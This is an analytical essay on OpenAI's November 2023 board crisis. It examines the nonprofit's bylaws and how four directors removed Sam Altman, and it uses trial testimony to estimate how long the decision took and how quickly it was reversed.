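# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis as evidence of how AI companies decide

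## Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff then threatened to quit, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him were due to leave. The board had the legal right to fire him, but the crisis cast doubt on whether the people with that right at an AI lab can make their decision last.

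According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI to its charter. That is roughly right about the outcome but slightly oversimplifies it. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, record that one of the directors who had fired Altman kept his seat, and that Altman returned as chief executive without a place on the board. "Commercial interests" also lumps together employees, a corporate partner and outside investors, who could each make different threats.

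Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against Altman and OpenAI and lost after a trial in 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Fortune (2026) reported the testimony of two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman. Helen Toner testified that there was no single cause, but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". A law firm that later reviewed the affair for the new board concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. The grounds for the firing therefore remain in dispute, although the board clearly had the power to fire him, at least on paper.

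### Having the right to decide, and making it stick

An amateur football club can illustrate the difference between *decision time* and *reversal time*. The club's rules let its committee dismiss the coach. The committee first seriously discusses this on 1 March and votes for it on 15 March. The decision time, from the first serious consideration of an action to the vote or order that authorizes it, is two weeks. The players hear the news at six on a Friday evening and refuse to play in Sunday's match, and by noon on Sunday the committee has reinstated the coach. The reversal time, from when others learn of a decision to when somebody undoes it, is 42 hours.

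The committee had *formal authority*, the legal right to make a decision, which comes from statute, bylaws or contract. It lacked *effective control*, the ability to ensure that a decision is carried out. That ability depends on people and resources the decision-maker may not command, and in this case it depended on eleven people.

A *world-altering act* is a deliberate, hard-to-reverse use of advanced AI that changes who can build or use such systems. Alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, call it a "pivotal act". Unlike a committee that dismisses someone, a lab that authorized such an act might get no chance to reconsider four days later.

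### From the charity down to the staff

A charity, OpenAI, Inc., founded in Delaware in December 2015, was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. Its directors, the *nonprofit board*, fired Altman. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general that includes the founding documents, shows that the charity, unlike an ordinary company, had no capital stock, so nobody could buy a stake in it. None of its income or assets could ever go to the benefit of a private person.

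That made it hard for OpenAI to raise money. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no legal form that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first. It therefore created a business under the charity that could take investment and give employees a stake, with a cap on what investors and employees could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the charity.

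By 2023 there were more links in the chain. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* sets them out in order. OpenAI, Inc. wholly owned and controlled a company called OpenAI GP LLC, which in turn controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the charity, the employees and the investors, and this holding company was the majority owner of OpenAI Global, LLC, the *capped-profit company*. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global, meaning a claim on part of its profits. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025.)

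OpenAI had both a GP company and a holding company to separate control from profit. Investors could buy a share of the profits through the holding company or directly in the company at the bottom of the structure, but control ran through OpenAI GP LLC, which the charity alone owned.

OpenAI's employees held profit interests instead of the shares or options that another startup would have given them. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023) gives the terms for one of the companies through which people held these interests. Members held units that entitled them to part of future profits. By default, a quarter of the units vested after one year and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three. Members who left forfeited their unvested units, and lost their vested units too unless they signed a general release of legal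 claims within 60 days. Members could not sell or transfer units without the company's consent.

A notice on the first page warned members that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. Because the company promised no payouts and employees could not freely trade their units, a company-approved, organized sale was probably their most realistic way to turn the units into cash. In November 2023, one was pending in the form of a *tender offer*, in which outside investors buy shares or similar interests from employees. It valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The company had about 770 staff by then, up from around 100 when it set up the capped-profit business in 2019.

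### Why investors had no vote

In a venture-funded startup, Fan and Nguyen explain, investors usually get preferred shares and board seats, which let them influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. OpenAI's investors got neither. The charity had no shareholders to elect its directors. Under its 2016 bylaws, only the corporation's "members" could elect or remove a director, and the directors were the only members, so the board elected itself.

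According to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, investors in a charity-owned business can take a share of the profits, but they typically get no board seat and no say in choosing directors, because either would look like a conflict of interest.

Directors of any corporation owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone else. OpenAI said on its website, in a passage that Fan and Nguyen quote, that each director had to perform those duties to further its mission, safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits people broadly, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors". AGI meant a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The board had the authority to determine when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover it.

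The nearest thing humanity has to a representative is the state attorney general, with whom charities must register and who supervises them. Investors, for their part, had been warned. The 2019 announcement describes a purple box at the top of the paperwork, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake.

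WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* reports that Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and says the board had "complete, unchecked power" to remove the chief executive. That description is accurate with respect to investors but slightly too strong overall, because an officer kept any rights under an employment contract and the attorney general could investigate the charity's conduct. Three days after the firing, Confino (2023) also observed in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft was backing OpenAI with billions of dollars but could not tell it what to do.

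Microsoft had presented OpenAI's non-profit control as an attraction. On 10 November, a week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence in technology from a non-profit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The quoted phrase was a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

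### Six directors, four votes

Six people sat on the nonprofit board that November:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president of the company and chairman of the board.
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

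The first three worked for OpenAI. The other three were independent directors who, by OpenAI's account, held no equity in it. Altman's only stake was a small indirect one through an investment fund. So at least three of the four directors who fired him held no equity, while Microsoft and the other outside investors had money at stake but no vote.

Fan and Nguyen doubt that the independent directors were as independent as that label suggests. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat platform that they regard as a competitor to OpenAI's products, though D'Angelo has described it as more of a collaborator. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes risks from AI seriously. Fan and Nguyen suggest that these ties may have influenced their decisions. The evidence for this consists of affiliations, such as seats on the advisory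 board of a research organization, which are a reason to consider the possibility but fall well short of showing why either director voted as she did. Toner testified under oath that her reason was concern about Altman's candour.

The distinction between inside and independent directors mattered in practice. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025), taken for the Musk case, Sutskever testified that he sent his 52-page memo about Altman to the independent directors rather than the whole board because he was having the discussions with them.

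The 2016 bylaws gave four directors two ways to remove a chief executive who was also a director, but only one let them do so without his knowing in advance.

One way for the board to act was to hold a meeting. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present could pass a motion. But whoever called the meeting had to give every director at least 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message, or four days' notice by post, so Altman and Brockman would have had two days to lobby or to warn the staff and Microsoft.

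The second route was *written consent*, which let directors act by signing a resolution instead of holding a meeting. Acting as members of the corporation, the directors could do anything this way that they could do at a members' meeting, "without prior notice", if enough of them signed to pass the motion with every member present and voting. With six members, that took four signatures, since three would only tie. They could remove a director this way with or without cause.

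Altman would hardly have signed. Brockman, who according to Fan and Nguyen was not part of the meeting at which Altman lost his job, resigned the same day. That leaves Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner: exactly four, with none to spare. Any one of them could have stopped the whole thing by declining to sign. (The sum worked only because three other directors had left earlier in 2023.)

A majority of the members could remove a director by signing a written consent. The chief executive, however, is an officer, whom the board appoints and removes, and the bylaws required every director to consent when the board acted without meeting. Four signatures out of six were therefore not enough to remove Altman as chief executive, but the four could have done it in two steps. First, they would sign as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, which would also end the two men's membership.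 The four would then be the entire board and could remove Altman as chief executive by signing unanimously. This sequence is an inference from the text of the bylaws, though it is hard to see how else four people could have done it on paper without giving notice.

This version of the bylaws dates from January 2016. It allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI's March 2019 announcement listed eight, so the members had probably amended it by then and may have changed other clauses too. The majority rule seems to have stayed in force. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of court documents, reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. According to Schizer, a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. This account is second-hand and comes from one side's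 expert, but it agrees with the 2016 bylaws.

Removing two directors also left a board of four, on which three votes made a majority. Sutskever soon changed his mind and signed a letter calling for Altman's return, which he testified he did to keep the company from being destroyed. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have outvoted him at any meeting they called, and no investor or employee had a vote that could stop them, but they agreed to take Altman back.

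## How long did the board take to decide to fire Altman?

How long the board took to decide depends on when you start counting. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who removed Altman, had been considering it for at least a year by the time they signed. The talks among all four probably lasted a few weeks. The removal itself needed only their four signatures, which can be collected in a few minutes. It therefore helps to date six stages separately: one director's private doubts, the change in the board that made a majority possible, the talks among the directors, the gathering of evidence, the vote and the announcement.

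Most of the dates rest on Sutskever's memory. He gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 and testified at the trial on 11 May 2026. His stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), and he said at his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Even so, his testimony was awkward for both Altman and the board. He confirmed that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and he faulted how he and the other directors had fired Altman.

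### A year of private doubt

When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever at the deposition how long he had been considering Altman's removal, he answered, "At least a year." That puts the start in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, or earlier. He objected to the word "planning", though, because for most of that year he did not think removal was feasible.

News reports of the trial differ on what Sutskever spent about a year doing. A Reuters report carried by CNA said he had been gathering evidence for the board, and that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, "for a long time". Another version of the Reuters story, *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, says the two discussed Altman's behaviour for a long time and talked about removing him afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI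 Chat With Musk* says only that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for a year, and that he collected supporting screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. He may have saved some material earlier, but the year of evidence-gathering described in headlines was probably a year of considering removal plus a much shorter period of collecting evidence. A full year spent building a case for the board would have been much closer to a plan.

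The independent directors had doubts of their own. In a May 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman could always give an innocuous-sounding explanation when the board raised a concern. After "years of this kind of thing", she said, all four directors concluded that they could not believe what he told them. By her account, the distrust went back well over a year. But she was explaining why the board had done nothing for so long, and directors can distrust a chief executive for years without seriously considering firing him, so those years don't count as decision time.

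### Nine directors become six

Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". This happened through what he called "a sequence of rapid departures". He could not remember exactly who had left or why, only that their reasons differed. Three members left in 2023: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas. OpenAI had not filled their seats by November.

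Before the departures, Sutskever and the three independent directors who later joined him held four of the board's nine seats, one short of a majority. The first departure left eight directors, so a majority still required five votes. The second left seven and lowered the requirement to four, which gave the group a majority. The third only reduced the number of possible opponents from three to two.

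This assumes that all three of the departing directors would have backed Altman. *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the Wall Street Journal's 2025 investigation of the firing, makes the same assumption. He counts five of the nine as loyal to Altman and is amazed that Altman let three allies go without replacing them. But Zilis may not have backed Altman. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT without any communication to directors, and that she had raised concerns about Altman internally in "a couple of instances" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). If she would have voted with the other four, there was a majority against Altman even on the board of nine. Her testimony deserves some caution too, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his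 children. In any case, Sutskever acted on his belief that he did not have the votes.

The departures also make it harder to say when to start counting. If "serious consideration" requires believing the option is available, only the part of Sutskever's year after the board got smaller counts, but the full year counts if it only requires thinking hard about whether something ought to happen. He was probably serious from the beginning, since he was watching for a time when there would be enough votes.

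### The talks begin

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Two years later, Sutskever remembered the paper's praise for Anthropic but could not recall its criticism of OpenAI. He thought publishing such a paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and testified that at one point he had expressed support for the idea.

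So Sutskever was willing that autumn to lose Toner, one of the three directors whose votes he would soon need to remove Altman. If Altman had replaced her with an ally, the board would have split three to three and the motion would have failed.

According to thezvi's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave over the paper, but McCauley had not said this. thezvi considers this alone sufficient grounds for dismissal. This second-hand account is weaker evidence than testimony, but it would explain the timing well. The directors could check the claim by asking McCauley, and once they knew it was false, they had every reason to compare what else Altman had told each of them.

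Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). This was unusual, because Sutskever said he had not interacted with Toner or McCauley very frequently that year. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Directors in that position depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. McCauley said in her deposition that OpenAI's nonprofit structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. When Sutskever, the chief scientist, told the independent directors that they could not rely on Altman, he gave them reason to doubt one of their main sources of information.

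The date of his first approach is uncertain. Toner said that the situation reached a crisis after her paper appeared. If the talks began no earlier than 1 October and ended with a vote on 16 November, they lasted at most 46 days and may well have been shorter.

### A memo by disappearing email

After some discussion, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, and recalled him asking something like whether there were screenshots. Sutskever then wrote the 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He told the directors his view before he sent it. He wanted Altman fired, though he said the memo was meant to make the directors aware of the problem.

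He arranged the memo around episodes, among them:

- Altman's alleged misstatement to Murati about a safety review.
- His alleged retaliation after Murati gave him critical feedback.
- A dispute over Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who while at OpenAI had wanted to run all its research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions.
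- Conflicting promises to Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, about how the company would be run.

Sutskever had experienced the conflicting promises himself, but he relied on Murati for much of the rest. Most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from her, including, he thought, one of a text exchange between Brockman and Altman. A passage about how Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, also came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim about Brockman's previous job without asking Brockman.

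OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the other people named in the memo. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on some of the meetings between Murati and Altman. To his knowledge, no other director had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom the memo listed as a witness, and neither had he. He had suggested that the directors talk to two more people, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether they had. When the lawyer asked why he hadn't approached these people himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

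This is a serious weakness in the memo, but it does not make the contents false. At his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed that review, but realized in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand. Sutskever had passed on the central accusation without checking it, but Murati, its source, has since supported it under oath. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A short conversation with Kwon could have settled much of it in 2023.

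The board also had sources other than the memo. According to the Journal, Murati brought complaints to the board herself, and Toner found through her own enquiries that Altman had overstated which products had passed a safety review. Sutskever could testify only to the checks he knew about, so the other directors may have done more checking than he realized.

Accounts of the file's length also differ. Musk's lawyer described the Altman memo as 52 pages long, and Sutskever agreed. In April 2026, The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages. The magazine may have included Sutskever's separate memo criticizing Brockman, which he also sent to the board. That memo would then have been about 18 pages long, though this is a guess. For the Altman memo alone, 52 pages is the better figure.

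Sutskever sent the Altman memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. Copies survived, and the memo became an exhibit in Musk's case.

### What the directors held against Altman

McCauley's account of the board's reasons was similar to the "pattern of behavior" Toner described. She testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" and that there had been "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. She also described reports of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. The evidence for the individual complaints varies in quality.

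The grievance about ChatGPT's launch has the strongest support. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that the board learned of the launch through social media. Zilis, who was on the board at the time, described the board's alarm. But the grievance was already old by November 2023, and Toner added that she was used to the board not being informed. This suggests that the launch mattered mainly as an example of how Altman treated the directors.

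Murati's testimony about the lawyers' clearance concerned safety reviews, as did two further complaints reported by the Journal. Altman allegedly told directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. He also allegedly let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and did not tell the directors. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer explains why directors might regard such conduct as grounds for dismissal, but it isn't evidence that the conduct took place, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

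The Journal also reported the complaint about OpenAI's startup fund, which the company used to invest in other businesses. Altman had taken ownership of the fund without telling the board, and said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. Even if that explanation is true, the directors could still have been right to object, because a board is supposed to know what its chief executive owns.

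Murati's testimony is the hardest to interpret. She said that Altman told different people opposite things, created "chaos", undermined her and set executives against one another. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always." Yet she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him. Sutskever said he had discussed Altman's removal with her beforehand. The two accounts are compatible if she listened without agreeing, or if she changed her mind once she saw what the firing was doing to the company. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) is less charitable and finds that the records Murati produced mostly confuse her own story.

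Altman told the court under oath that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This general denial does not settle whether he was dishonest in any particular episode.

thezvi argues that the firing was about ordinary executive misconduct, and that Altman's allies invented the story of a revolt by people worried about AI safety. The testimony mostly bears him out, since the directors talked about honesty far more than about the dangers of any particular model. Safety was still part of the reason honesty mattered to them. Some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews, and McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

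None of these complaints required the board to vote in mid-November rather than in December or January, so something else must explain the hurry.

### What the directors gave up for secrecy

The directors most likely decided quickly because they were afraid Altman would find out. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The fear was reasonable, since Altman needed to win over only one of the four directors. He also had friends among the staff and at Microsoft who could have pressed the directors before they voted. Each extra week of talks, and each extra person who knew about them, made a leak more likely.

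Secrecy therefore allowed the directors to hold their vote, though they gave up nearly everything they could have learned by asking around. Interviewing any of the people named in the memo might have confirmed or refuted an accusation, but those people worked for Altman, and he might have heard about the interview within the hour.

The directors also could not ask employees for their views. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He was badly wrong, as almost all of them soon threatened to resign. A few honest conversations with senior staff could have corrected his mistake.

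Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never received a clear explanation for the firing, and he described the episode as "amateur city". The directors had no legal duty to consult Microsoft, but the success of their decision depended partly on how Microsoft responded.

The directors' strangest decision was to ask Murati to become interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. According to the Journal, as thezvi reports it, they were counting on her support and stayed quiet about their reasons partly to protect her as a source. As thezvi points out, that was no reason to withhold an explanation from her, because she already knew what she had told them.

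Not all of this was a deliberate trade-off, though. Secrecy explains why Sutskever did not show the memo to Altman, but not why he failed to check its contents. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about that, he did not mention secrecy. He said that he fully believed Murati and that it had not occurred to him to ask anyone else. Secrecy also did not rule out all checking, since Toner's discovery about the safety approvals shows that a director could test a statement by Altman without revealing a plan to dismiss him.

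Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He said he had since learned that first-hand knowledge is important and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He made these admissions under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, and they help OpenAI's case, but they also match his account of what he did. A more thorough process might not have saved the decision, since the directors' opponents could have used the extra time too.

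### From the vote to the announcement

Field reports that the four directors signed a document on 16 November. This was very probably the written consent that removed Altman. If so, when the board met without Brockman the next day, it was carrying out a decision it had already made. OpenAI announced the same day that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". At most about a day and a half passed between the signatures and the announcement.

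| Stage | Date | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever privately considers removal | November 2022 or earlier | Sutskever's deposition; CNA | High for Sutskever; the other directors may have started later |
| A majority becomes possible | During 2023, as three directors leave | Sutskever's deposition | High for the year; the exact point depends on how Zilis would have voted |
| The directors begin to talk | Probably October 2023 | Fortune; CBS News | Medium |
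| Sutskever prepares the memo | After the talks begin and before the vote | Sutskever's deposition | High for the order, low for the exact dates |
| The directors vote | 16 November 2023 | Field | Medium, because it rests on one report |
| OpenAI announces the firing | 17 November 2023 | Observer | Very high |

"Over a year" measures how long Sutskever, an influential insider, wanted Altman gone before he had the votes to remove him. It is a poor measure of how carefully the board deliberated, because for most of that time Sutskever was not deliberating with anyone. The board could therefore still have rushed the decision.

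The board itself seems to have taken a few weeks to decide, probably no more than six or seven. During that time, the people with formal authority to fire Altman discussed it together, asked for evidence and had a chance to test it. This is therefore the relevant figure for judging how much scrutiny the decision received.

The estimate of "minutes" covers only the last step, signing the written consent. It is inferred from the procedure, which requires signatures but no debate, and not from a witness's timing of the vote. It does show that once four directors had agreed, the rules guaranteed no warning to anyone outside the group, so Altman, the staff and Microsoft had to object after the vote.

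## What happened between the firing and the reinstatement?

Altman, the staff and Microsoft needed about 105 hours to undo the board's decision. The directors told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November that they were firing him, and late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle to take him back. In between, the directors lost their interim chief executive, appointed another who criticized the firing as soon as he took the job, and discussed a merger with a rival. One of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman also changed sides.

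### Counting the hours

The count starts at noon on Friday, when Altman joined a video call, according to *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023). The news was public within 40 minutes, as *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported it at 3:40 p.m. Eastern time, or 12:40 p.m. in San Francisco. Murati must have known slightly before Altman, because the board had to ask her to take over. But Altman was probably the first person outside the board with a strong reason to fight the decision, so noon is the sensible starting point.

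The end time is harder to establish. Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) dates the announcement of the deal to "late Tuesday night", and the Los Angeles Times' *Five days of chaos* reports that Altman was back by Tuesday evening. "Late" suggests between 9 p.m. and midnight, but a New York programme may have used Eastern time, three hours ahead of San Francisco. The announcement therefore probably came between 6 p.m. and midnight Pacific time, or 102 to 108 hours after the call.

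Altman's formal reinstatement took much longer. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported it on Wednesday 29 November at 5:15 p.m. Pacific time, about 293 hours after the call. The shorter figure better measures the reversal time, because the directors had abandoned their decision by Tuesday night. They presumably kept their formal powers for another eight days, but they could hardly have used them with most of the directors due to leave and nearly the whole staff ready to quit.

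| Pacific time | Event | Hours since the call | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 Nov, noon | The board tells Altman | 0 | De Vynck and colleagues |
| Fri 17 Nov, by 12:40 p.m. | The firing becomes public | Under 1 | Robison |
| Fri 17 Nov, later | Brockman resigns | Under 12 | Good Morning America |
| Sat 18 or Sun 19 Nov | Directors talk to Anthropic | 12 to 60 | Sutskever's deposition |
| Sun 19 Nov | Emmett Shear replaces Murati | 36 to 60 | Good Morning America |
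| Mon 20 Nov, by 7:45 a.m. | Sutskever apologizes and threatens to quit | Under 68 | Fortune |
| Tue 21 Nov, late | Agreement in principle | 102 to 108 | Good Morning America |
| Wed 29 Nov, by 5:15 p.m. | Formal reinstatement | At most 293 | Metz |

### The executives turn against the board

When it announced the firing, OpenAI (2023) said the board expected a "seamless transition" to Murati, who already led research, product and safety, while it searched for a permanent chief executive. The directors also expected to keep Brockman, who would give up the chairmanship but stay at the company and report to its new head.

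Sutskever told Brockman the news on a second video call, within about half an hour of the first. Brockman quit the same day, and three researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, followed him. Pachocki's resignation must have been especially unwelcome, because Sutskever had complained in his memo that Altman made conflicting promises to the two of them, and Pachocki was now leaving in support of Altman.

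The board gave employees little reason to take its side. It told them that Altman had not been candid but gave no examples, although the directors had a 52-page memo listing alleged ones. At an all-staff meeting, Sutskever defended the firing and denied that it was a hostile takeover. According to an internal memo obtained by Axios, the board had not acted over "malfeasance", which must have made it harder to guess what Altman had done wrong.

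The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman went home after his firing and enlisted Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, along with former staff and lawyers. He insisted several times that every director who had supported his removal should resign.

By Saturday, Altman may have nearly won his job back. The Verge reported that day that the board was discussing his return, and then that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass. If this is right, the board was ready to give up its decision within about a day and a half, and the two sides spent the other three days fighting over the terms. But this is only one outlet's reporting, and Altman's side had an interest in making his return look inevitable.

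In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting between the directors and the executive team at some point after the firing. The executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and argued that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that it would be consistent, and he thought she had said so "even more directly than that". Neither he nor OpenAI's lawyer, who raised the subject, gave her exact words.

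Toner's answer follows from the directors' duty to put OpenAI's mission first, though it sounds reckless if you think of her as a company director. A board that could never accept the company's destruction would have to give in to anyone who could credibly threaten to destroy the company. Sutskever partly agreed. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but he thought it "definitely" would not have done so in November 2023.

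A better objection than the one the executives made is that if OpenAI collapsed and its researchers carried on together somewhere else, the world would lose the nonprofit's oversight without necessarily getting safer AI. Toner's principle could be right in general and still lead to a bad decision that weekend. It was also unlikely to persuade executives whose help the board needed to keep the company running.

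The executives' side also applied pressure. In December 2023, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### The talks with Anthropic

On Saturday or Sunday the directors considered a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to Sutskever's testimony. The Information points out that the deal could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. Amodei and his sister Daniela had left senior jobs there in 2020 over disagreements about how to run an AI company.

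Sutskever said he heard about the proposal from Toner on a call among the directors, who then held a call with the Amodeis and at least one other person from Anthropic. He remembered that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly". Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* suggests that the problem was the two companies' complex agreements with investors, but this is a guess. According to press reports from the time, Amodei refused to negotiate. That fits a proposal that failed for practical reasons, but it fits less well with the excitement Sutskever remembered.

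The witnesses disagree about what the other directors thought of merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" with the idea, while the others were "a lot more supportive" and none was unsupportive. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive. At the trial he again confirmed that the board had met Anthropic and said he was "not excited" about a merger, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

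After the deposition became public, Toner wrote on social media, "This part is false", in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. She said she was not the one who had set up the call with Anthropic, and she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported a merger.

Sutskever's and Toner's accounts conflict less than her post suggests. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, so Marketing AI Institute overstates his testimony when it says he identified her as the person who suggested the merger. Toner did not deny that the call took place. They disagree about whether D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner liked the idea of a merger.

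Neither account settles whether board members supported the proposal. Sutskever was under oath, but he was describing other people's attitudes two years later, and he disliked the proposal so much that he could have mistaken a willingness to listen for support. Toner knows her own views better than he does, but she was defending her reputation in an unsworn post. The safest conclusion is that the board listened to the proposal and Sutskever opposed it.

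OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. That connection would be a good reason for Toner to be careful in any dealings with Anthropic, but it is not evidence that she wanted a merger.

Whoever made the first approach, the directors were discussing a takeover of OpenAI's leadership within two and a half days of announcing an orderly search for a successor. They had evidently not decided who would run the company if Murati couldn't or wouldn't do it for them.

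### Three chief executives in three days

Murati had little interest in running OpenAI without Altman. She testified that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she worried about it "completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The directors had counted on her support because she had complained about Altman, but someone can believe a chief executive misleads people and still think removing him would be worse than keeping him.

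By Sunday the board had clearly lost the support of Murati, whom it had just put in charge of the company. Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters that day to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati intended to rehire both men and discussed this with D'Angelo. According to Bloomberg, she, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap were also pressing for a new board. The directors were therefore negotiating against most of the people who ran the company from day to day.

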